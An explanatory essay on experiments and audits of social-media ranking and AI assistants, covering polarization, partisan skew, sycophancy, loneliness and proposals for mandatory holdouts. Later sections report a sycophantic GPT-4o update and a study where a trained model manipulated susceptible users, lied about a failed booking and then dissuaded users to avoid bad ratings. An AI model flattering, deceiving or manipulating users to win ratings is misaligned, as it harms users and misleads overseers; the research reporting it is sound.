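*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects last. It used an extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of US volunteers on desktop computers from September 2024 to February 2025. The study compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own and included 9,386 people who had kept the extension for at least a week. Two rankings promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from credible sources.

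Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of this, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one fell by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. The effect was 0.044 for added news and 0.042 for the ranking that also demoted outrage. The other three rankings had smaller effects that were not individually significant, and the study could not establish that any ranking was better than another.

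Such a small effect is hard to measure. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. If 29% of them were in the control group, as in the full sample, simply comparing the groups' answers would have a standard error of about 0.036, which is larger than the effect. Stray and colleagues instead compared how much people had changed since their first survey. If r is the correlation between someone's earlier and later answers, the standard error becomes

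0.036 × √(2 × (1 − r))

or about 0.016 for a correlation of 0.9. A survey just before the election added more data. The result was significant at the 5% level, one of three significant findings among the ten main outcomes the researchers had planned to examine. It is good evidence of a small effect, but it needs replication.

This positive result is closer to Meta's null results than the headlines suggest, because an effect of 0.027 is within the range Cunningham considers compatible with the 2020 experiments. The studies also tested different changes, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that this is the most likely reason for the different findings. It also argues that a platform-wide change would have a larger effect, because it would also apply on phones and give creators a reason to post differently. This is plausible,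 but the experiment did not test it.

The effects on time spent provide some evidence about the platforms' objectives. If a ranking maximizes the time people spend, any change to it should reduce that time. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so X's ranking was probably not maximizing desktop time, at least for these users. It could have been maximizing something else, such as phone use or advertising revenue. People also reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings, so the extra time on X doesn't necessarily mean they liked the feed more.

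Researchers cannot use browser extensions to determine whether a ranking system optimizes for an effect, because the extensions edit a feed the platform has already selected. The blocking test described earlier requires retuning the ranking, which outsiders can't do on Facebook or X.

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that independent researchers can run their own recommendation systems for live users on open networks such as Bluesky. They may be able to run a blocking test there. They would be testing their own ranking rather than a company's, and volunteers in both groups would still read many of the same people's posts. But the test could show how often ordinary tuning for clicks leads to an objective that nobody specified.

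## Audits with test accounts and paired feeds

Outside researchers can also study a feed without changing what anyone sees. In a paired-feed audit, they capture, at the same moment, the posts a platform's ranking would show a user and the posts that user would see in chronological order. In a test-account audit, they use automated accounts, or "sock puppets", that follow a script and record what the platform recommends. In a data-donation audit, volunteers give researchers a record of what they saw. These audits don't require a control group inside the platform, but they do require access to its data, which a company can restrict unless the law prevents it.

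Researchers can't observe the same person's mood both with and without the ranked feed, but they can observe both of that person's feeds. For user *i*, the effect of ranking on some feature of the posts, such as how angry they are, is

dᵢ = mean over the ranked posts − mean over the chronological posts

The result is the average of dᵢ over all participants. Because each participant serves as their own control, a few hundred can be enough.

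### Angry tweets that people did not want

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline while hiding the page from view. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order.

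| Outcome | Effect of ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

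Both timelines drew on the same choices about whom to follow, so those choices cannot explain the differences. Users wanted to see the political tweets selected by ranking less, so Twitter was not simply finding the ones they would have picked for themselves. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used data from volunteers' browsers and similarly found that ranking amplified emotional and toxic tweets.

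Ranking made readers feel more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test which versions bring people back, and people should be more likely to return if they feel good.

The anger could be an unintended objective if it makes people reply, but it is a by-product if they would reply just as often to a calm tweet on the same subject. The audit cannot distinguish these explanations, because it changed neither the tweets nor what Twitter rewarded. Piccardi and colleagues later found that hostile political posts on X got no more engagement than moderate ones. This favors the by-product explanation, but only weakly, since the platform had changed by then.

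The researchers also tried a different objective, re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see tweets like them and keeping the top ten. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side, and less hostile by dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A company that adopted this objective would therefore need to watch for the new side effect of shielding people from criticism of their own side. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one avoided much of the problem. The re-ranking had only 20 or so tweets to draw on, half of them picked for engagement, so it is weak evidence of what a platform could do with its full supply.

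### Why right-leaning accounts gained

Efstratiou and colleagues used the same data to find out which accounts benefited from ranking. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of the 376 saw each account in the chronological feed and in the ranked feed. Elon Musk's account reached 94 people in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one, while the Associated Press and the *New York Times* lost most of their audience under ranking. Ranking generally increased the reach of right-leaning accounts and reduced that of left-leaning ones.

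The team then ran a regression on 2,667 accounts to see what predicted these changes. Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted gained, as did accounts that posted more "agitating" tweets (ones that stir up conflict). Both were more common on the right. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if leaning made no difference, and 28 left-leaning ones, about half the expected number. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's tweets were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. After the team adjusted for these and other differences, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones.

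This does not explain the whole tilt, because left-leaning accounts still lost reach relative to neutral ones after the same adjustment. Adjusting for Musk's attention could also hide a political preference, because if Twitter had deliberately promoted accounts close to its owner, it would mostly have promoted right-leaning accounts. The measure of agitation is rough, since it comes from a language model that the team checked against one researcher's labels for 200 tweets. Efstratiou and colleagues say that their findings are not necessarily causal.

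A later audit of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the values that 715 Americans said they held with the values expressed in their feeds in fall 2024. For posts from accounts people followed, the average correlation was 0.30. For posts that ranking promoted, it was −0.15, and the mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

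People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. X gives predicted replies much more weight than predicted likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts they dislike, and that the ranking learns from this to show them more such posts. If so, the system selects posts because they provoke disagreement, although nobody specified that objective. The evidence is thin, because only 149 participants supplied usable engagement data and replies were 6.8% of engagement. X could test this by removing replies from the score for a random group of users and retuning their feed.

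An audit of Twitter feeds around the 2022 US midterm elections shows that replying cannot fully explain any individual feed. For *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026) created 20 accounts that each began by following one Senate candidate and then followed six more accounts twice a day. The accounts never liked, posted or replied. For the 18 with complete data, the team collected about 50 tweets from each feed twice a day from November 2 to 25, just after Musk bought the company.

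On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), ranking moved the average author 0.12 to the right. Whom an account followed mattered far more, with a difference of 1.54 between accounts with right-leaning and left-leaning networks. Part of the shift for left-leaning accounts may have come from a drop in election content, from 30.5% to 24.9% of tweets, which would pull their average towards zero, but this does not explain why the feeds of neutral and right-leaning accounts also moved right. The test accounts never engaged with anything, so the ranking must have relied on other information, such as whom they followed and what other users engaged with.

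### The chronological feed is itself a choice

A chronological feed gives more space to accounts that post more often, so it is not a neutral record of a user's choices. Suppose someone follows five left-leaning and five right-leaning accounts, and the left-leaning ones post three times as often. Right-leaning posts then make up 25% of the chronological feed. If they make up 40% of the ranked feed, ranking has amplified them by 60% when the baseline is the chronological feed, but reduced them by 20% when the baseline is the share of followed accounts that lean right (50%).

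Duskin and colleagues' left-leaning accounts showed a similar pattern. Their chronological feeds leaned further left than the accounts they followed, and ranking brought the feeds closer to those accounts. For neutral accounts, the chronological feed leaned left of the accounts they followed and the ranked feed leaned right of them, so ranking favored the right compared with either baseline. Efstratiou and colleagues also repeated their comparison using the accounts participants followed as the baseline. Right-leaning accounts appeared in Democrats' ranked feeds about twice as often as this baseline predicted, and in Republicans' feeds 13% more often. The tilt is therefore not just an artifact of comparing with chronological order.

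Other audits use baselines that measure different things. Epstein and colleagues compared the ranked feed with all the posts available from followed accounts. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Grabowicz, 2025) compared how often politicians appeared in test accounts' feeds with how often they posted. Politicians from the governing SPD appeared 12 times less often than they posted, while the far-right AfD had more content in the feed than any other party. With this second baseline, a party that posts a lot but interests few people will look suppressed.

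Whether ranking appears to improve a feed also depends on the denominator. For left-leaning accounts in the midterm audit, ranking cut links to unreliable sites from 0.7% of tweets to 0.1%, but their share of all links rose from 3.8% to 9.0% because ranking had removed most links of every kind. Ranking therefore reduced total exposure to unreliable sites, but these figures are not evidence that it prefers reliable sources.

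### Giving test accounts a real history

A scripted account that clicks every recommendation shows where the recommender leads, but not where a person would have gone without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, dealt with this by giving bots the viewing histories of real people. They selected 125 histories from a large US panel, most of them from people who watched a lot of far-right content. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from each history. One then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the others chose from YouTube's recommendations by simple rules, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar. The researchers defined the person's own contribution as

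preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

The gap was positive for all three rules, so the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had. After adjustment for viewing history, it was between 0.016 and 0.047 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. It was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos.

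In another experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a moderate person's watch history. After 30 to 40 of these, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, although a few remained on the home page after 90. A recommender that gained from keeping people on far-right content would probably have kept recommending it, so this is evidence against such an objective on YouTube in early 2023. The experiment doesn't show whether YouTube had such an objective before it changed its algorithm in 2019.

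The method doesn't fully separate the algorithm from the user, because the real people had also been using YouTube's recommendations. If the recommender had given someone a taste for far-right videos years earlier, that taste would count as the person's own preference. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers.

TikTok is harder to audit because its algorithm chooses nearly everything in the main feed. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran new accounts on 21 phones each week for 27 weeks. Most of the accounts watched up to 400 videos supporting one party and then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favoring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Anti-Democratic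 videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw.

Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of a feed driven only by public figures such as likes, plays and follower counts. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that the real skew was substantially larger than any of the models predicted. TikTok can also use private data, such as how long each person watches, and Republican videos may have done better on those measures, so the gap does not establish that TikTok favored Republican content for its own sake. The starting videos were not perfectly matched either, since eight of the 12 Democratic sources were officeholders and the Republican sources were more often independent creators. The researchers say they cannot determine the mechanism.

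Results also depend on what the test accounts are scripted to do. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched partisan videos did not get a meaningfully political feed, so the researchers added active searches. Auditors of X must also choose whom their accounts follow. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) limited its partisan accounts to following media and political figures, which makes the comparison clean but the accounts unlike typical users. Platforms can also interfere with the script. Only 323 of the 567 TikTok runs were usable, partly because TikTok flagged accounts as bots.

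### Comparing audits with Twitter's holdout

Paired feeds miss slow effects that a never-exposed holdout can capture. Both of a user's feeds contain posts from accounts the user followed because of the algorithm, so comparing the two feeds leaves out the algorithm's influence on whom people follow. Twitter's comparison with its permanent control group includes that influence. Neither method removes the influence of ranking on what other people write.

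Audits are also poor at measuring changes in people. Test accounts have no opinions to change. Milli and colleagues surveyed real people, but asked how they felt just after reading each tweet, and those feelings may fade.

| Question about Twitter | Permanent control group, 2020 | Audits, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Did ranking favor the right? | Yes, in six of seven countries | Yes, in both the midterm audit and the paired feeds |
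| Did it favor politicians? | Every party gained reach | Politicians' share of tweets rose in the midterm audit, but government accounts lost reach in the paired feeds |
| Did it favor the extremes? | Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones | Ranked political tweets were more partisan |

The agreement about the right is fairly strong evidence that the tilt was real, because the methods have different weaknesses and the tilt appeared both before and after Musk bought the company. The disagreement about politicians could reflect the different periods or definitions, or the fact that the midterm accounts started by following Senate candidates. More frequent visits can also raise a party's reach in the control-group comparison but not in paired feeds. The results about extremes are compatible because one covers tweets by legislators and the other covers political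 tweets by anyone.

Audits are inexpensive, so researchers can repeat them to see whether a skew grows as a company releases new versions, as it might if launch tests were selecting for it. On TikTok, the feeds of both Democratic and Republican accounts became more partisan during the 2024 campaign, but the skew between them stayed roughly level over the 27 weeks. This gives no sign that TikTok's updates were increasing the skew, although six months is a short time and the approaching election was changing what people posted.

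## Randomized evidence on AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants, like platforms that run feeds, choose between versions partly by testing them on random groups of users. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT partly because it did well in such a test, then withdrew it within days.

### How a launch test approved a sycophantic assistant

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals and trains it to give more answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.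 The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The test compared versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process and launched the model based on the positive results. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. According to The Decoder's summary of *New York Times* reporting, the version had won its A/B tests because users came back more often.

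The randomization worked, but the outcomes were poorly chosen. Training had rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, and the test measured those same ratings. Such a test can show that a model has become better at winning approval, but not whether it did so by being useful or by flattering people.

Flattery was probably an unintended objective. Nobody specified it, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings would favor it. The anger and the impulsive decisions could be by-products of the flattery. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't include the most useful comparison, with the same update trained without the ratings.

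### Would a longer test have caught it?

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Two trials suggest that the GPT‑4o update would still have passed a longer test that measured the same outcomes.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how much an assistant acted like a friend. The study used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers can add to a model's internal activations to make it warmer, or subtract to make it colder. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked with one of five versions for 5–10 minutes every weekday. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session,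 the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

People became more attached to the warm versions. They reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, a gap that widened over the month, and about 6 points more interest in future AI companionship. Their emotional health was no better or worse (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). A company that judged versions by how many users return might therefore favor warmth even more in a long test than in a short one. The trial can't confirm this because its daily sessions were scheduled.

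The effects on engagement and attachment peaked at half the maximum dose of warmth. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model rate 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was a little over halfway to the dose with the strongest effects. We would expect a rise across so many products if companies were selecting for warmth through users' reactions. But companies also make assistants friendlier on purpose, in which case warmth is part of the specified objective.

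In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy directly. They randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to four groups and analyzed data from 1,364 of them. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks, one with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, one with a neutral version and one with a challenging version. The fourth group had no assigned assistant. People consistently felt best understood by the sycophantic version and found it the most helpful. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

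The trial did find negative effects on outcomes that a launch test would not normally include. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They were nearly as inclined to ask the assistant for personal advice as to ask friends and family, but they spent no less time with other people. The researchers registered social satisfaction only as an exploratory outcome, and they chose topics where uncritical support could do damage, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller.

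With about 400 people per group, OpenAI would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. If the April update's effect was a quarter as large, OpenAI would have needed about 6,300 people per group, a small fraction of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. But the test would have taken several weeks, and OpenAI would have had to think of asking users about their friendships.

It would have been quicker to take random conversations from both groups and count how often each version flattered its users. That could have exposed the problem before the launch, without a long holdout. But only a longer experiment could measure the update's effects on people's relationships.

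### Comparing people with and without an assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues' no-AI group is of limited use as a control. It completed only the first and last surveys, so it has no data on outcomes measured weekly, such as the preference for AI advice. Its members had no task between the surveys and could presumably keep using their own assistants, so they may not have gone without AI.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier trial by MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to one of three types of conversation. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season could have caused the drop. Participants who used ChatGPT for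 longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how long to use it, so longer use may not have been the cause.

With daily use held constant, people who used either voice mode were slightly less lonely than those who used text. This comparison is hard to interpret because the voice modes increased use, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. If longer use makes people lonelier, holding it constant hides part of the voices' effect. A company choosing by minutes of use alone would have picked the engaging voice.

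Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI, in standard deviations |
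|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 |
| Emotional state | No significant effect |
| Daily time spent working | No significant effect |

The result for loneliness has a p-value of 0.028, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. Zhao and colleagues chose a sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3, so the estimate is imprecise. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up AI may expect to feel more sociable.

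Uneven dropout adds to the uncertainty. About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey. If the missing members of the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed by

0.10 / 0.26 ≈ 0.4 standard deviations

and the other group's dropouts were typical, the effect would vanish. That would be a fairly large difference, and reweighting the data to account for dropout gave similar results. The finding is credible, but it needs replication.

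The loneliness looks like a by-product of the assistant's usefulness. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and without it some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. An assistant that answers such questions well will replace some of these conversations, even if loneliness doesn't raise its ratings. Loneliness could become an unintended objective if lonely people returned more often and the developer chose versions by return rates. This experiment can't test this because it compares ChatGPT with no assistant rather than comparing different versions.

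As with X's feed, taking an assistant away may not undo all of its effects. The reduction in loneliness was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, perhaps because the assistant had become a bigger part of their routines. Zhao and colleagues point out that experiments introducing people to AI will become harder as non-users disappear, which will make withdrawal experiments more important.

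The longest follow-up, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), surveyed 114 of the 149 people who had completed a five-week experiment a year earlier. One group had used an assigned assistant for at least ten minutes a day to discuss social and emotional matters, while the other had used AI as usual. The follow-up compared the original groups, now with 69 and 45 members, and found no significant differences in problematic use, loneliness or dependence. But with groups this small, it could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.5 standard deviations. The people who did not respond were also younger, more impulsive and more likely to have had a mental health condition than those who did. The study measured the lasting effect of five extra weeks of emotional conversations rather than the effect of a year with an assistant, and a larger sample would not have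 changed that.

### Testing people without their assistant

Some effects of an AI assistant appear only after people lose access to it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave a random group of participants access to GPT-5 while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. This group solved more problems than the control group while it had the assistant, but on the last three it solved only 57%, compared with 74% for the control group, and skipped more.

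That first experiment exaggerated the gap. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could easily solve three with an AI assistant. Only 6 of the 191 people with AI were missing from the final sample, compared with 43 of the 163 in the control group. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, the researchers based exclusions on a test that everyone took before getting any help. The AI group solved 71% of the last three problems and the control group 77%, still a significant difference. The difference in skipping, 10% compared with 7%, was not significant.

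The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may reflect existing differences between the two groups of users.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short to measure how someone's abilities change over a year. Even so, they show that a holdout for an assistant should include some tests that everyone takes without help. If a company measured only the quality of finished work, people with the assistant could appear more skilled while becoming less able to work alone.

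The loss of practice is probably also a by-product, since complete answers are convenient whether or not they weaken users' skills. But people who can no longer do a task alone have a reason to return, so a launch rule based on retention could favor assistants that solve problems for users over ones that teach them.

### Manipulating only the users who reward it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) controlled the reward themselves. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on conversations rated up or down by simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as using drugs. Most rated sensible advice highly, but 2% rated encouragement highly instead. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encourage them,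 while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

An average would hide this, because nothing would change for 98% of users and the average rating would rise as the susceptible users became happier. The trained model also scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, which rarely contain the cues that triggered the behavior.

Researchers can test whether an assistant targets certain users by giving it pairs of nearly identical users. When Williams and colleagues changed only a user's described personality, the same model switched from sensible advice to encouragement. Such a switch is better evidence of an objective than finding that harm is concentrated in vulnerable people, who might suffer more even if the assistant treated everyone alike. A company could use real conversations to choose which traits to vary, then test each new version of its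 assistant on pairs of invented users.

Another of their settings is in effect the blocking test described earlier, applied to a system whose reward is known. A chatbot tried to book a trip, but its booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and gave poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying, but it began to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

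The model had found another way to avoid bad ratings, as we would expect if training selected for avoiding them. This supports using the blocking test on real assistants, though we can't tell from a single case how often the test would give the right answer. Reading the model's reasoning would have been less reliable, because in the therapy setting the model almost always justified harmful encouragement by saying it was good for the user.

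All the users in these experiments were language models, so the results don't show how common such targeting is among real assistants. But real people sometimes reward flattery, and an assistant with memory may have far more information about its users than the assistants in these experiments had.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed a persistent holdout for ChatGPT, its memory or its advertising. It may have one privately, as Facebook did, and it certainly has the tools to run one. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* notes that OpenAI bought Statsig, an A/B testing platform, in September 2025.

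ChatGPT's memory would be a good candidate for a holdout because OpenAI can withhold it without taking the assistant away. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) says users can turn memory off, but those who do are not a random group. Kirk and colleagues assigned memory at random and found that it mostly had no effect over four weeks, although it made people see the assistant as slightly more like a friend. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, so the effect may depend on how the rest of the model behaves.

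OpenAI's *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT*, the Romanian edition of its page about testing ads, reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" in a March 2026 update. That result could be based on a comparison with a randomized group that saw no ads or with earlier months. If OpenAI used earlier months, other changes to ChatGPT could have hidden a loss of trust caused by ads.

OpenAI has also supported randomized trials by outside researchers. Its *Better answers, broader thinking* describes a 2026 trial with Bocconi University, in which more than 1,000 students completed an assignment with or without ChatGPT. The trial covered a single assignment, so it can't show what happens over months of use.

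### Designing a holdout for an assistant

A company can withhold its own assistant from a control group, but it can't stop those people from using a rival's. Suppose an assistant raises loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and 60% of the control group uses a rival with the same effect. The measured difference would be only 0.04 standard deviations, and the company would need about 9,800 people per group to detect it instead of about 1,600. The company would also be measuring the effect of its own product when similar ones are available, not the effect of AI assistants in general.

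Jobs create a similar problem, because people whose employers expect them to use an assistant will use it at work even if the lottery assigns them to go without it, and keeping it from them could harm their careers. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those who depended on it most. Even so, about 19% of those in the 14-day group who finished the study broke the rules.

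Frequent updates also make it difficult to keep a control group on an old version. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year. People stuck with that version would soon have a much less capable assistant, and many would leave.

It is more practical to withhold a single ingredient.

| What the company withholds | What the holdout gets | What the difference measures | Main difficulty |
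|---|---|---|---|
| The whole assistant | Nothing, or a rival's product | The effect of this product while others exist | People switch |
| A year of updates | Last year's model | All the year's changes together | The old model is much less capable |
| Memory or advertising | The current model without that feature | The effect of the feature | The rest of the model keeps changing |
| Training on user ratings | A current model trained without them | The effect of optimizing for ratings | The company has to maintain two models |

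The last design is the most useful for finding unintended objectives. With each release, the company would train two versions of the same model, one with user ratings as a reward and one without. Each randomly assigned group would keep its type of model through every release, so the comparison could run for years even though no single version lasted that long. Both groups would have a capable assistant, so users would have less reason to switch and the holdout would be easier to justify.

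A second model would be expensive to train, check and run. But OpenAI says it already tests many training changes separately before combining them in an update, so it would have part of the process in place. The company also couldn't use ratings or return rates to choose between candidates for the second model, because its launch tests would then reintroduce the selection it had removed from training.

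Such a holdout would avoid some weaknesses of trials with recruited volunteers. *Long-term Measurements (2026)*, a survey of methods for studying long-term AI use, lists dropout from scheduled sessions and changes in behavior under observation among the problems with such trials. Members of a company's holdout would use the assistant as they normally do. The company would still need to survey some of them about their relationships, test their skills without help, and reach people who had stopped using the product.

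If people given the ratings-trained model became lonelier, we would know that training on ratings was responsible, but not whether loneliness itself helped earn good ratings or only accompanied something else that did, such as answers so complete that people no longer needed to ask a friend. The company could then train a third version that gives equally complete answers but suggests talking to other people when that would help. If further training on ratings removed those suggestions but not other advice of similar length, that would be evidence that keeping people apart earns better ratings.

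## Rules for who runs and checks holdouts

Only OpenAI can withhold a ratings-trained model from a random group of ChatGPT users, and OpenAI would also decide what to measure, when to stop and what to publish. Each of these choices can change the result. In the Perion test, ads raised revenue per user after 14 days and lowered it after 90, so a company free to choose the length afterwards could have reported either. Choosing the outcome afterwards is just as effective. A test at the usual 5% level wrongly reports an improvement 2.5% of the time. If a feed has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one appears to improve is therefore

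1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

A company could publish that outcome, leave out the other 19 and never state anything false.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposal

In March 2025, the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposed that platforms continuously run holdouts lasting at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and submit the experiments to an independent audit. In November, its *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) turned the proposal into draft legislation for US states.

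Product teams judge their experiments by "company-selected metrics", according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's guide for EU policymakers. The institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that most platforms do not run holdouts for longer than a business quarter. The institute's main argument is that platforms would design feeds in users' interests if they had to publish long-term results, because otherwise everyone could see that users were less satisfied than those in the holdout.

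Under the bill, a platform would have to exempt at least one group of users from changes to its recommender's design. Each year, it would publish its measures of "long-term user value", with averages for the holdout and for all other users. These measures use surveys and stated preferences instead of clicks, and are meant to capture what people want on reflection. The platform would also pay for a yearly audit and give the auditor full access to the necessary information and operations.

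This is a frozen holdout, so it would miss any effects the feed had on people before the holdout began. The bill also doesn't require random assignment, without which the comparison would be of very little use, and it doesn't require the platform to publish sample sizes and standard errors. It leaves the state's attorney general to decide how holdouts are built and what details are disclosed, and the attorney general's rules could add both requirements.

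The platform also chooses the measures, which is a more basic problem for finding unintended objectives. Because the bill requires the platform's default feed to maximize at least one of those measures, the published comparison would mainly show how well the feed achieves its specified objective. A feed that raised satisfaction scores and also made people angrier could get an excellent report. If the incentive argument is right, companies would tune their feeds to do well in the comparison, and the holdout would become part of the optimization process. A regulator could reduce this problem by adding outcomes that the company does not optimize.

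The bill would also require platforms to disclose each year the goals and metrics they use to judge the teams that design recommenders, which an auditor needs to know.

### Objections to mandatory holdouts

The most serious objection to requiring holdouts on small platforms is the burden. The Knight-Georgetown Institute acknowledges that a large holdout can slow testing of features a small service needs to grow, yet its model bill sets no minimum platform size. A platform with 100,000 users would need outcomes from about 3,200 people in the holdout to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Exempting small platforms would be sensible.

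Even a large platform could have trouble if each state required its own holdout, because the bill counts only users located in the state. Suppose a platform has 3 million users there, holds out 1% and gets survey answers from a tenth of each group. The smallest effect it could reliably detect would be

2.8 × √(1/3,000 + 1/297,000) ≈ 0.05 standard deviations

That is almost twice the effect on polarization that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found. One national holdout would be cheaper and more precise, if state regulators accepted its results.

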